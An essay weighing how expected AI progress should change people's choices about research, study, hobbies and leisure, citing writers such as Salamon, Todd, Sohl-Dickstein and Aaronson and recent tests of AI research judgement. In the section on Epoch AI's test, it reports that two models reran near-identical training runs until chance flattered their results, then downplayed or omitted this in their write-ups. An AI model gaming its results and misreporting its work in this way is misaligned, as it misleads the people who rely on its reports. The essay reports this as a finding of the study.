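An astronomer's research can wait for AGI to speed it up, at least if he does it only for the results. Nobody needs to know before 2035 how small galaxies formed, and the galaxies will still be there to study. Medical research is different, because some patients would die waiting. AI may also do much of AI safety research better later, but that research is most useful before AGI arrives.

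Research results are only one benefit of study, and some of the others are harder to postpone. A bookkeeper who studies medieval history mainly for enjoyment and understanding could read about the Hundred Years War in 2035 instead of 2027, but she wouldn't get her 2027 evenings back. She could make up the reading only if she were alive in 2035 and had the time. If the transition to advanced AI had gone well, she would probably have so much free time that an extra evening with a book would be worth less to her than it is now. She also can't leave the reading to AI, because she wants to understand the war herself.

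People can postpone learning something they will use only after AI has changed the world, such as Greek to read Homer in retirement. For a skill that earns money, waiting may be a mistake even if AI eventually takes over the whole job. Todd points out that partial automation often raises employment and pay. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and their number has grown despite long-standing predictions that AI would put them out of work. Cash machines cut the number of tellers needed to run each bank branch by about half. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another twenty years. Someone who put off training until AI's effect on an occupation was clear could miss its best-paid years.

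The claim that other pursuits can wait is true mainly of research that people do for its results, where a few years' delay harms nobody. People who want to be first to discover something can't wait, and skill in directing AI is worth having while AI still needs direction.

### Whether more hours bring more results

Even where both claims hold, the argument doesn't establish how many hours to move. Doubling the hours rarely doubles the good done by someone who already works on a problem full time.

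Suppose the astronomer has taken the job and works forty hours a week, then gives up five hours of reading novels and natural history to work forty-five. If he is tired and the extra hours are half as productive as the others, they add the equivalent of two and a half normal hours, or about 6 per cent. He gains nothing overall if giving up the reading makes his first forty hours 6 per cent worse, which seems a small drop for someone whose job is to have ideas.

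In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon considered what people should give up and what they should keep. Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and had met many people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI. Her answer depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep, exercise or leisure, but this leaves them less able to work later. Someone trying to solve a problem in the next five hours may be right to skip sleep, but someone trying to solve it over the next year will do better after a normal night's rest.

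Her answer also depends on whether people have an accurate "map", meaning they know which actions would help. A family that will lose its home unless it pays the mortgage knows what it has to do, and a parent might sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Salamon thinks people without a good map should protect their general abilities, which they build by reading widely, learning crafts, making friends and following their curiosity. They can't tell in advance which of these will matter. The table shows what her two principles imply together.

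| Length of the emergency | People know what would help | People don't know what would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Suspend most of ordinary life, including sleep and leisure | Change much less, and protect general abilities even though time is short |
| A year or more | Keep sleep and exercise, and give up some hobbies and wide reading if the task needs the time | Live mostly as usual, with study, hobbies and friendships |

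Salamon put AI in the bottom right-hand cell. In 2022 she said she would not be too surprised if the period of greatest risk were only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She based her conclusion more on the lack of good maps than on the length of time, so shorter forecasts since then don't refute it.

She wanted people to work on AI safety while keeping their hobbies and interests, and thought that most people who burned themselves out on a particular plan might have contributed at least as much by building general abilities. She also opposed setting aside romantic relationships or plans to have children, though she called this the hardest of her opinions to justify.

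Several people had told Salamon that effective altruism or AI safety work had made them unable to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. She guessed that in most cases this had also made them less useful for AI safety. Anecdotes from people she happened to talk to don't show how common the problem is, but they describe a loss that can't be measured in hours alone. Someone who stops reading history for two years may no longer be able to enjoy it afterward, and would then lose more than two years of reading.

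### Whether a deadline narrows thought

A deadline can also reduce the number of ideas people consider. Suppose a policy adviser becomes convinced that AGI will arrive in 2028. She drops a scheme to train civil servants in AI because the first of them would finish in 2029. Two years later, forecasters are predicting 2031, and the government has nobody who can check what AI companies tell it. The scheme might still have been a poor bet, but once she settled on 2028, she stopped comparing it with other options.

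A later reviewer of Salamon's post recognised the attraction of this state of mind, because in a fire all the moves are forced and nobody has to weigh difficult choices or take responsibility for everything else. The reviewer also noticed that calling something an emergency is an effective way to get attention, and concluded that real emergencies are rarer than they seem.

Schmied gives a more general reason for caution. People who can't be sure whether their work helps or harms need to keep checking. But the harder they push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it and the less time they have to question it. So, other things being equal, they should push less hard. Schmied supports the psychological claim mainly by calling it well known, and admits that other considerations might outweigh the argument. Even so, many people have been too busy with a project to ask whether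 it was a good idea.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that questioning your own plans can be a way of trying hard, and that the danger is rushing in a direction chosen beforehand. Another suggested that a group might reason well even if its members didn't, just as a court can reach the truth by hearing two biased sides. Schmied doubted this, because a business that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt, but nobody gets feedback from the distant future. Schmied also guessed that the people with the most influence in the field are often those who work hardest, which would make their mistakes more serious.

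Defenders of the argument can answer Salamon by saying that people understand better than they did in 2022 what would reduce the risk from AI. Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* makes specific proposals, including an independent body to test the latest models and publish the results, legal support for whistleblowers, and emergency plans that include an off-switch. As for narrowed thinking, Todd advises most people not to act as if nothing beyond the next three years matters. Someone can work urgently on an agreed proposal and still set aside a day each month to ask whether it is the right one.

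This is a fair reply for people who can act on the proposals. A lawyer who drafts protections for whistleblowers has a much clearer idea of what would help than Salamon's readers had, although the law may still have unintended effects. Most other people still lack a clear idea. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October conference in Berkeley attended by AI researchers, executives and campaigners. Steve Newman, whose institute ran it, told them it was becoming impossible for any one of them to make sense of developments, and Pariser sensed dread "bordering on panic" beneath the friendly surface. If people who follow AI for a living can't keep up, an amateur is unlikely to find the best way to help by giving up a hobby and reading about AI every evening.

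### Whom the argument binds

The argument is strongest for people like the astronomer, whose skills are in demand and whose present work can wait. He should at least spend a few weeks talking to people in the field and applying for jobs, since that takes little time and he will learn from the replies whether his work would be as valuable to AI as he hopes. If he gets a good offer and values astronomy mainly for its results, he should probably take it, ideally on leave from his university in case the forecasts change again. If working out how galaxies form is what he most wants to do, moving to AI would be a real sacrifice. Many people would admire him for making it, but the argument doesn't show that he must, because it assumes he can return to astronomy later.

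Once he is working on AI full time, the argument gives him very little reason to hand over his evenings as well.

A student who leaves now to help in case the shortest AI timelines are right could contribute less overall if two more years of study would lead to a job with real influence. Students can find out whether to leave by applying for a summer fellowship while still enrolled.

The bookkeeper has good reason to do something, but not to give up medieval history. She might donate, spend two hours a month on a charity's accounts, and keep twenty hours a year for letters and meetings when her parliament is debating an AI bill and they might make a difference. This may also ease her mind. Todd told Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he feels a bit less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing it. She would spend 44 hours a year in total, which is less than one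 of her five free hours a week, and could keep reading about the Hundred Years War in the other four.

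## The argument for doing other intellectual work before AI overtakes it

A number theorist who hears that AI may match the best human experts by 2029 could drop number theory and work on AI. She could also work on number theory harder than ever, because these may be the last years in which a person can prove anything important first. Her reasons would go something like this:

1. Some goods of intellectual life, such as finding out what nobody knew, are open only to people at the frontier of a field.
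2. AI may take over the frontier within a few years.
3. People should seek a good that is about to vanish before goods that will still be there later.
4. So anyone who cares about being at the frontier of another field should work on it now, with some urgency.

### What a deadline brings forward

A deadline is a reason to hurry only with things that lose their value after it. Suppose the number theorist has time for one more project before the change. She could study a famous proof until she really understands it, which is worth 10 to her now and would still be worth 9 afterwards, because she wants to understand it herself. Or she could prove a small new theorem, which is worth 6 now and nothing once AI has proved it. She should prove the theorem first, even though she values it less, because she can then study the proof later and get 15 in all, compared with 10 if she starts with the proof.

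But she may not be alive or free to study after the change. If the chance that she can still study is p, putting the theorem first is worth 6 + 9p on average, which is more than 10 only when p is above about 44 per cent. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone should do whatever they value most, since every pursuit would end on the same day. The case for hurrying to make discoveries is therefore most persuasive to people who expect the change to go fairly well.

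*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a half-joking essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the opportunity sound much larger. It is addressed to well-off people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before it is too late. Alexander compares the last years of the human era to classical Athens. He argues that if humanity spreads across the galaxies, a great many historians will study the few people alive now, so readers should make art, support a cause or "discover something interesting" instead of chasing money. His example is St Veronica, who gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion and now has churches in her name. But Veronica had no plan to be remembered. If a small kindness is enough to interest future historians, nobody needs to change how they spend their time to be remembered, and studying number theory is no better a way to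 do it than being kind.

### Lederman on being first

Lederman grew up in a house where scientists were heroes and discoveries were life's greatest achievements. He also loved the polar explorers and saw them as the last of their kind. Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogsleds. Scott had abandoned his motor sledges and hauled his supplies by hand. He arrived a month later and saw Amundsen's flag. He wrote of reaching an awful place "without the reward of priority", and died on the way back. In 1926, Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship.

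Mathematics has already had a smaller loss of this kind. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 digits, calculated by hand, but a mistake at the 527th made the rest wrong. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of primes, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. Sixty years after his death, a machine could produce the table in a day. Lederman is sad for Shanks but doesn't mourn hand calculation. He seems to fear something closer to the gradual disappearance of the dialects in his wife's home valley in the Italian Alps. Those dialects have a word for every stage in preparing a chestnut. The old people there grieve for that way of life but don't want the poverty back.

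A pessimist could argue that discovery is good for its own sake, so its end would be an irreparable loss. Lederman was once drawn to this argument but now rejects it. Suppose it turned out that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think this made Fleming's life worse, because he still relieved an enormous amount of suffering. Lederman concludes that being first doesn't matter and that a discovery is valuable for what it brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

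The aliens take very little away from Fleming, though, because they never told anyone. Suppose instead that another doctor had published the discovery a year earlier, and factories were already making the drug when Fleming found it independently. He might have felt the same joy and understood just as much, but he would have saved nobody. He would have lost his contribution, which is the difference his work made to what people know and can do.

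The number theorist would probably feel the same way. She will feel robbed if she finishes a proof after eight years and finds that an AI company posted one the week before, but she will more likely be fascinated if she learns that aliens proved the theorem ten thousand years ago. She isn't first in either case, but only the company's proof makes hers unnecessary. Lederman seems right that priority matters less than people think, but AI can take away a contribution as completely as it can take away priority.

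Someone who shares Scott's feelings could insist that being first is valuable in itself, but they would have to say whom they want to beat. If they must be ahead of every mind in the universe, the aliens really would spoil Fleming's discovery. If they only need to be the first human, they can still achieve that after an AI has found the proof. They could most naturally reply that they want to be first among those whose results reach other people, but then they care mostly about contributing.

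If the value of proving a theorem lies in the contribution rather than in being first, it matters how far ahead of AI the proof comes. A week's lead gives people only one more week of knowing the theorem, so the number theorist gains almost nothing by racing to prove what AI will soon prove anyway. She would do better to choose work that might otherwise never get done, such as asking a question nobody has thought to ask.

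### Two mathematicians whose problems AI solved

In October 2026 something close to this happened to Dana Moshkovitz, who studies the limits of efficient computation. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), writes in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had been working towards for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is NP-hard, meaning that probably no efficient program can do it.

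Aaronson guesses that she was feeling every possible emotion. She could take some comfort in having been right that the conjecture was true, which many colleagues had doubted. Her own messages that night were mostly about the mathematics. She wrote that the paper was impossible to read without AI's help and its central construction was bizarre, that there might still be a more natural proof, and that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", meaning the machines. She could no longer be the first to prove the conjecture, but hardly anyone understood the new proof yet, so she could still contribute one that people could follow.

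Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford seems to have minded less. He fell in love with a family of problems about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 4, 5 and 6. After four years he solved one, which became the basis of his thesis, and he then spent three years on another. Then he got an email from Liam Price, a 23-year-old without a mathematics degree, whose AI had solved it in about 80 minutes. Lichtman read the output for an hour, decided it was correct and the idea excellent, and now describes AI as a kind of collaborator, according to Linternaute's *Mathématiques : l'homme qui travaillait depuis 7 ans à déchiffrer une énigme* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. But he had already solved one of the problems himself, and a student three years into a first problem might have taken it much harder.

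Price's success also shows that mathematicians could miss out on a way of working, as well as on priority or the chance to contribute. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2026) distinguishes a creative product from a creative approach, and argues that some uses of AI in mathematics displace the creative use of a field's own expertise on a problem the field values. Price got the product, and the only expertise needed was Lichtman's, for an hour of checking. People who love using their expertise creatively have a reason to enjoy it while their field still depends on it, even if they are never the first to reach a result.

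Aaronson calls it "totally untenable" to say that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving open problems with AI, because anyone is free to try the problems and no one could enforce such a rule. Although the number theorist may have suffered a real loss, nobody has wronged her.

### Sohl-Dickstein's advice for the last years

People who do want to contribute before AI takes over still have to choose what to work on. Sohl-Dickstein (2025) tried to help young scientists choose in an August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*. He is a researcher at Anthropic, best known for originating diffusion models, a technique behind many AI image generators. On one slide, he gave himself two to five years to contribute intellectually to the world, or until some time between August 2027 and August 2030.

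A conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student expected AGI in about three years, and a little later described plans to finish a doctorate in two years, take a postdoctoral job and then look for a faculty position. Sohl-Dickstein objected that people who believe a forecast when they discuss it over beers shouldn't forget it when they plan their lives.

He advised the audience to make sure that a project would still matter when they finished it, and to avoid working extremely hard for two years on something they could have done "in three days if you just waited two years to start it". This favours fast, well-defined projects with many collaborators over slow, open-ended exploration, a conclusion he found "horrifying" but probably true.

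He also told them to ask how many other people were doing the same thing. If a result would have appeared at about the same time anyway, even the person who publishes it first has wasted their effort. He expected data sets, experiments that are hard to repeat and new ways of framing a question to last longer. Researchers once spent whole careers working out by hand which features of an image a computer should look for, and then larger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant.

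His advice about risk is less convincing. He thinks that because AI threatens every career, playing safe mostly means giving up reward, so people should go for what they most want. But a secure job is still worth having if the change comes late, and there is perhaps a two-in-three chance that AI won't have matched the best experts by the end of 2029. The talk also isn't a general argument that work in other fields is urgent, since nearly all the projects he recommended involve AI, including some that use it for fusion or weather research.

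### When waiting a year is faster

Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the choice between starting and waiting for computers, in a paper that took them two days to write. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months. If a job takes N months with today's tools, the tools double in speed every d months, and someone waits s months before starting, the job is finished after

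s + N × 2^(−s/d) months.

The same formula applies to AI tools. Suppose compiling grain prices from scanned medieval accounts would take an economic historian 24 months with current AI, and the tools double in speed every six months.

| Months spent waiting | Months of work | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 months |
| 6 | 12 | 18 months |
| 9 | 8.5 | 17.5 months |
| 12 | 6 | 18 months |
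| 24 | 1.5 | 25.5 months |

If he waits a year, he finishes six months earlier and does a quarter of the work, but waiting two years is too long. Waiting never helps him finish earlier if the job would take less than d/ln 2 months, which is just under nine months here.

The answer depends heavily on how fast the tools improve. If they double in speed every eighteen months, as computers did, the threshold rises to 26 months. The historian should start at once in that case, because waiting a year would delay the prices by about three months. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a stellar study that needed a specially built parallel computer, applied the 26-month rule to its own calculations and found them short enough to start immediately. If the tools stop improving altogether, waiting a year delays the work by a year. *Simulations* (2012) warns that Moore's law, the trend behind the rule, is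 an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The same is true of any trend in AI.

The formula also assumes that people keep the tools they start with. A new computer costs money, but a historian can usually switch to a better AI model on the day it comes out. If his earlier work carries over and he always uses the latest model, he would finish in about eleven and a half months by starting now, sooner than with any of the waits in the table. Waiting would still save him labour.

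### What waiting loses

So far only the finished list of prices has counted, but the historian may have wanted something else from those 24 months. By reading the accounts himself, he would learn to decipher the handwriting, notice when a bailiff was probably cheating, and picture how a manor got through a bad winter. Information Matters' *In Defense of Human-Led Science* (2026) argues that part of the value of research is how it changes the people who do it, so the years of training are not just an inefficiency to remove.

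If he learns about the same amount in each month of work, waiting a year would get him the prices six months sooner, but he would learn only a quarter as much. Waiting is therefore a bad choice for someone who mainly wants to know the fourteenth century. It makes more sense if most of the work is copying figures into a spreadsheet, because he could leave the copying until AI can do it and spend the spare months reading the most interesting accounts closely.

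People also have to live long enough to benefit from waiting. Shanks's table of reciprocals was the sort of job to leave for a faster machine, but such a machine didn't arrive until sixty years after his death.

### Taking the trip to Italy now

Some people extend the argument from discoveries to experiences in general. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) first advises people who expect AGI within a decade to take the family trip to Italy now, because if AGI goes well, they will be so much richer that the money saved by not going will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they could be dead. It also recommends spending more time with grandparents, who may not live until medicine can greatly extend their lives, while there will be plenty of time to hike in the Andes later.

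The advice in the list is to hurry to Italy and put off the Andes, though both will still be there later. The trip to Italy would use savings that may lose much of their value to their owner. Putting off the Andes leaves time for a grandmother who is 88, and her death would be just as close if nobody had invented AI. The list also includes advice against rushing to have children, because fertility medicine should improve.

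In the discussion of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, one reader objected that $1,000 in the stock market might become $1,000,000 by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. The author replied that such returns were possible but too unlikely to plan on, and that the advice was mainly for people in their twenties and thirties saving for a retirement much like today's. The reader accepted that money might be worthless after AGI, and the author expected new policies to limit what people could do with it.

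The dispute matters less to someone deciding how to spend an evening, because time can't be saved for later. But the list does recommend taking up slow pleasures such as reading, writing and gardening before AI offers even more instant entertainment, because people who lose the patience for them may not get it back. On that view, someone who hopes to spend a long, leisurely future reading difficult books should learn to enjoy them now, while that is still fairly easy.

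### Whether hurrying spoils what it is meant to save

In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes living in two worlds. In the Fast World, everything will change within a few years. In the Slow World, there is always more time and it doesn't matter if a day is wasted. She thinks people trying to reduce AI risks should work in the Fast World but not live there.

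Her main reason is that living by a countdown makes everything else feel less important. Being happy for a friend who gets engaged means imagining the couple's decades together, and grief involves imagining the years without someone. A person who expects the world to end or become unrecognisable in two years can't fully do either. They may also start to pity everyone with a ten-year plan. If every opportunity looks like one of the last, they may spend money they later wish they had kept, or overlook things that take longer to bring benefits.

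Much of this applies to study. A student who has just begun Arabic enjoys her first month of learning the alphabet partly because she looks forward to years of reading. If she keeps asking whether she will be fluent before 2029, she will start to feel that she is falling behind. Researchers can spoil their work in the same way. Sohl-Dickstein's deadline discourages the open-ended exploration that many of them most want to do before AI can do it better, so they might spend their last years at the frontier on quick, safe projects they never cared about.

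Rafael Ruiz, in *Live like you only have 10 years left*, argues, against Sarah, that slowness is a form of denial. Ruiz cares about the big questions of philosophy, science and politics, finds weddings and evenings in the pub fairly trivial, and admits that this is unusual. One reader answered that a shorter life makes good ordinary experiences more important. Another said that moving faster doesn't mean achieving more, because hard problems need reflection and correction. A reader with experience of mania recognised some of its symptoms in the life Ruiz recommends. These are only individual reactions, but they suggest that living as if little time is left could help some people and harm others.

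Sarah agrees that she is deluding herself and says she wants to do it as thoroughly as she can. Sohl-Dickstein complained of the same self-deception in the graduate student. But Sarah may need less of it than she thinks. If there is an even chance that AI won't match the best experts until after 2035, someone who imagines a friend's long marriage is picturing a future that could well happen.

People can also plan for the date without thinking about it all the time. The number theorist could look at the forecasts twice a year, when she decides what to work on next. She might drop a problem that AI will probably solve by the summer and choose a stranger one that nobody else is trying. She can then work on that problem for six months without thinking about the forecasts.

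## Whether knowledge of other fields helps people direct AI

The number theorist has to know her field well to pick a problem that AI won't solve by the summer. Some writers think this kind of judgement is becoming more valuable because AI can do more of the work in every field, but somebody still has to choose what it works on and tell whether the results are any good. If they are right, AI's rapid progress makes studying mathematics or history more useful.

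Fast progress also shortens the time in which people can use their judgement. Suppose AI lets a historian direct four times as much research as she could do alone, making each year of her good judgement four times as valuable. If she can use that judgement for only three years instead of thirty, it is worth twelve years of her work without AI, down from thirty. The argument for learning other fields in order to direct AI therefore works only if people keep judging better than AI for long enough.

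### Learning to recognise a good answer

In an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher compared people who do research with AI to samurai, who train at dawn for a few decisive moments of combat but also study calligraphy and classical literature. The researcher would still study calculus, although AI already knows far more mathematics than anyone could learn in a lifetime. The researcher's aim is to know what to ask and what a good answer would look like, and to see within thirty seconds whether an argument solves the problem or sidesteps it, rather than to catch calculation errors.

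The researcher also thinks people still have an advantage in choosing what to think about. An AI asked about economics will probably reason about economics, so anyone who wants an unlikely connection with biology must already have some idea of it. Because AI can write a tutorial on whatever facts a person lacks, the researcher recommends reading to see powerful thinking in action, and prefers *The Wealth of Nations* or *On the Origin of Species* to a modern textbook.

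Commenters objected that subjects that sound prestigious aren't necessarily useful, and that people can fail at a practical task for reasons unrelated to their reading. They also thought such study shouldn't have to be useful to be justified. The first objection is hard to answer, because the post gives no evidence that calligraphy made anyone a better swordsman. The case for calculus is stronger than the case for the classics. Many arguments in economics use calculus, so someone who knows it can follow them, but it is much less clear how reading Adam Smith would help anyone judge a paper on protein folding.

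### Bessis on what stays with people

Bessis expects AI to scan huge numbers of papers, spot hidden connections, apply known techniques and write up what it finds. He accepts that this will be enough to produce original research, but such research can still be worthless. Someone has to ask why people are studying one thing and not another, whether they are happy with the results, and how the results help them make sense of the world. He thinks people will have to keep answering these questions because nobody can state them precisely.

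Bessis therefore argues that the doctoral student should master technical skills because learning them will "rewire your brain" and make it easier to work with whatever technology comes later, even if the student won't spend thirty years using the same ones. Art students still learn perspective for the same reason. He also suggests stepping back every year or so to try new tools and ask whether the research would matter to anyone outside a small circle of colleagues.

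Bessis's best-known example is a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said, "We should stop training radiologists now," because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Bessis writes that ten years later, the United States has a major shortage of radiologists. He thinks the advice would have been wiser if a radiologist's real job were spotting tumours on X-rays.

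Anyone who gave up radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's prediction probably lost a good career. But Todd pointed out that analysing images takes only about a third of radiologists' time. The rest of their work could have protected their jobs, and that explanation has no bearing on what is worth knowing. A shortage of radiologists also doesn't show that they still read images better than machines.

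Bessis's argument also depends on study helping people answer these questions. If the answers depend on what people are curious about, only people can give them, but nobody needs a doctorate to be curious. If answering well takes skill, study may help, but AI might acquire that skill too.

One reader told Bessis that caring about a subject doesn't make it valuable to anyone else, and that thinkers need outside feedback that can show them when they are wrong. Bessis replied that he meant a trained instinct, which had led him from proving theorems to writing about how people think mathematically. That reasonably describes his own career, but other people with the same training may have followed their instincts into work that nobody wanted.

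Even if human judgement stays valuable, few people may get to use it. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2024 a company where one person chooses among proposals from a pyramid of AIs. He suggested it might beat a company run by AI alone, because AI would make short-sighted choices. Such a company would value good judgement but need only one person to exercise it. By June 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic was saying that people made only a single-digit percentage of its directional decisions. Those decisions may matter most, but Anthropic doesn't need many people to make them.

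### Unfinished research for AI to continue

People can also direct AI by leaving it research to continue. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) makes this case for alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Some of this research, such as work on decision theory, could not be put to practical use for decades if only people worked on it. Even unfinished, it can guide the research of a later, more capable AI. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own choice of what to study. The argument doesn't require long timelines, because people can hand over the research whenever capable AI arrives.

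One commenter, Davidmanheim, agreed and added that people undervalue such research because they treat the most likely outcome as certain. Another, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than none, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. Researchers could spend the same hours making current systems safer, and a flawed theory might mislead later AI. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on theory naturally look for reasons it will still matter.

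That suspicion could apply to almost everyone who makes the argument from judgement, including Bessis, who makes his living by writing and thinking. It is a good reason to ask for evidence, but they could still be right even if they want the argument to be true.

The argument also justifies spending less time on other fields than its defenders may want. A historian could spend a weekend listing the open questions about her county's mills and explaining why each matters. An AI could work from that list in 2030 whether or not she had spent the years in between trying to answer the questions herself.

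### Tests of AI's research judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Groups of four experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and whose raters felt confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another researcher would agree with them an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

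Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers' opinions, which may be wrong. Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the raters or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

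In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' judgement over a whole project. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of credit per paper to run the AI, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

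The agents did all the engineering and came up with hypotheses much like the authors'. But they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small, inadequate tests, and finished with more than half their credit unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults the authors later found, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work.

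Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they might have favoured their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different company's model, and it failed in nearly all the same ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training technique. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to match the gain from a recent technique, unknown to them, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

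Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated almost identical runs until chance made their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. Someone who didn't know how repeated runs can mislead might have believed both write-ups.

Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper describing the technique, and it still couldn't match the original result. This makes it less likely that today's models could do much with a half-finished theory, although Vladimir_Nesov was thinking of more capable models.

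AI already does better than experts at the narrower task of choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight problems in AI research. Models and human experts, working under the same limits, chose experiments for a separate AI to carry out. The best expert on each problem needed about 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to do equally well (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), and Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much. But the problems were already set, and results came back quickly.

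People may still have an advantage over AI in choosing research questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with summaries of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. They usually preferred the newest models' research designs to Snyder's but found those models' questions much less valuable.

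The design comparison gave AI an advantage, because the models had read summaries of Snyder's work and many of his papers were decades old. The question comparison is hard to interpret, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, AI can't win by improving its questions, and it would also be hard for people to learn to ask better ones.

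*IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the opposite weakness. Six models were given the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which were compared with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the researchers' work but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst.

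### How quickly the gaps have closed

In Hall and Myers's test, graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Models improved little over nearly two years, but almost every leading model released from January 2026 onwards beat him. Someone looking at the results in 2025 might have expected human researchers to keep their lead for many years.

The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that AI has to learn without instructions. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which designed the games, had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, but its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra matched and then surpassed them.

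Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' advantage in computing time had doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they ignored computing time and compared only the final results, the doubling took nearly fifteen months, as it had since 2023. The three-month figure therefore exaggerates how soon AI will produce much better research.

Models have improved fastest at tasks where their attempts can be scored quickly. In TASTE the only score is other people's opinion, which may partly explain why most models do little better than guessing. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer that judged research reliably could provide a score for training, and this gap might then close quickly too. They don't know whether such a reviewer exists. Both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so the test couldn't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

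### How long a year's study takes to pay off

A transport planner might spend ten hours a week using AI to find out why people have stopped taking the bus. If she also studied statistics for five hours a week over a year of fifty working weeks, the course would take 250 hours. If it made her ten hours with AI a quarter more useful, she would gain the equivalent of two and a half hours a week and recover the 250 hours in two more years.

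| Increase in the usefulness of her ten hours | Hours gained each week | Years after the course to recover 250 hours | Years from the start of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 25 per cent | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for a real course. She would also gain something before the course ended, and might enjoy it enough not to consider all 250 hours lost.

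AI could make a planner's year of evening classes in statistics useless for directing it long before it matches the best statisticians, because it only has to judge an analysis of bus data better than she can. She may therefore not get the three years she needs to recover the time, even though there is about a two-in-three chance that AI won't match the best experts by the end of 2029. A statistician with twenty years' experience is in a better position, because she is harder for AI to overtake and has already done her training. The need to direct AI is a better reason for experts to keep using what they know than for anyone to start a new field.

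The planner may also know things that AI can't find in the data. For example, she may have learned from drivers that passengers avoid one stop because it floods. Even a better model would need someone to give it that information.

### Reading or practice

There seems to be no trial that compares broad reading with direct practice as preparation for directing AI, so advice about either is mostly guesswork. Researchers could run such a trial by randomly assigning people to a hundred hours of classic texts, statistics or supervised projects with AI, then testing which group chose better projects and caught more faults in AI's work.

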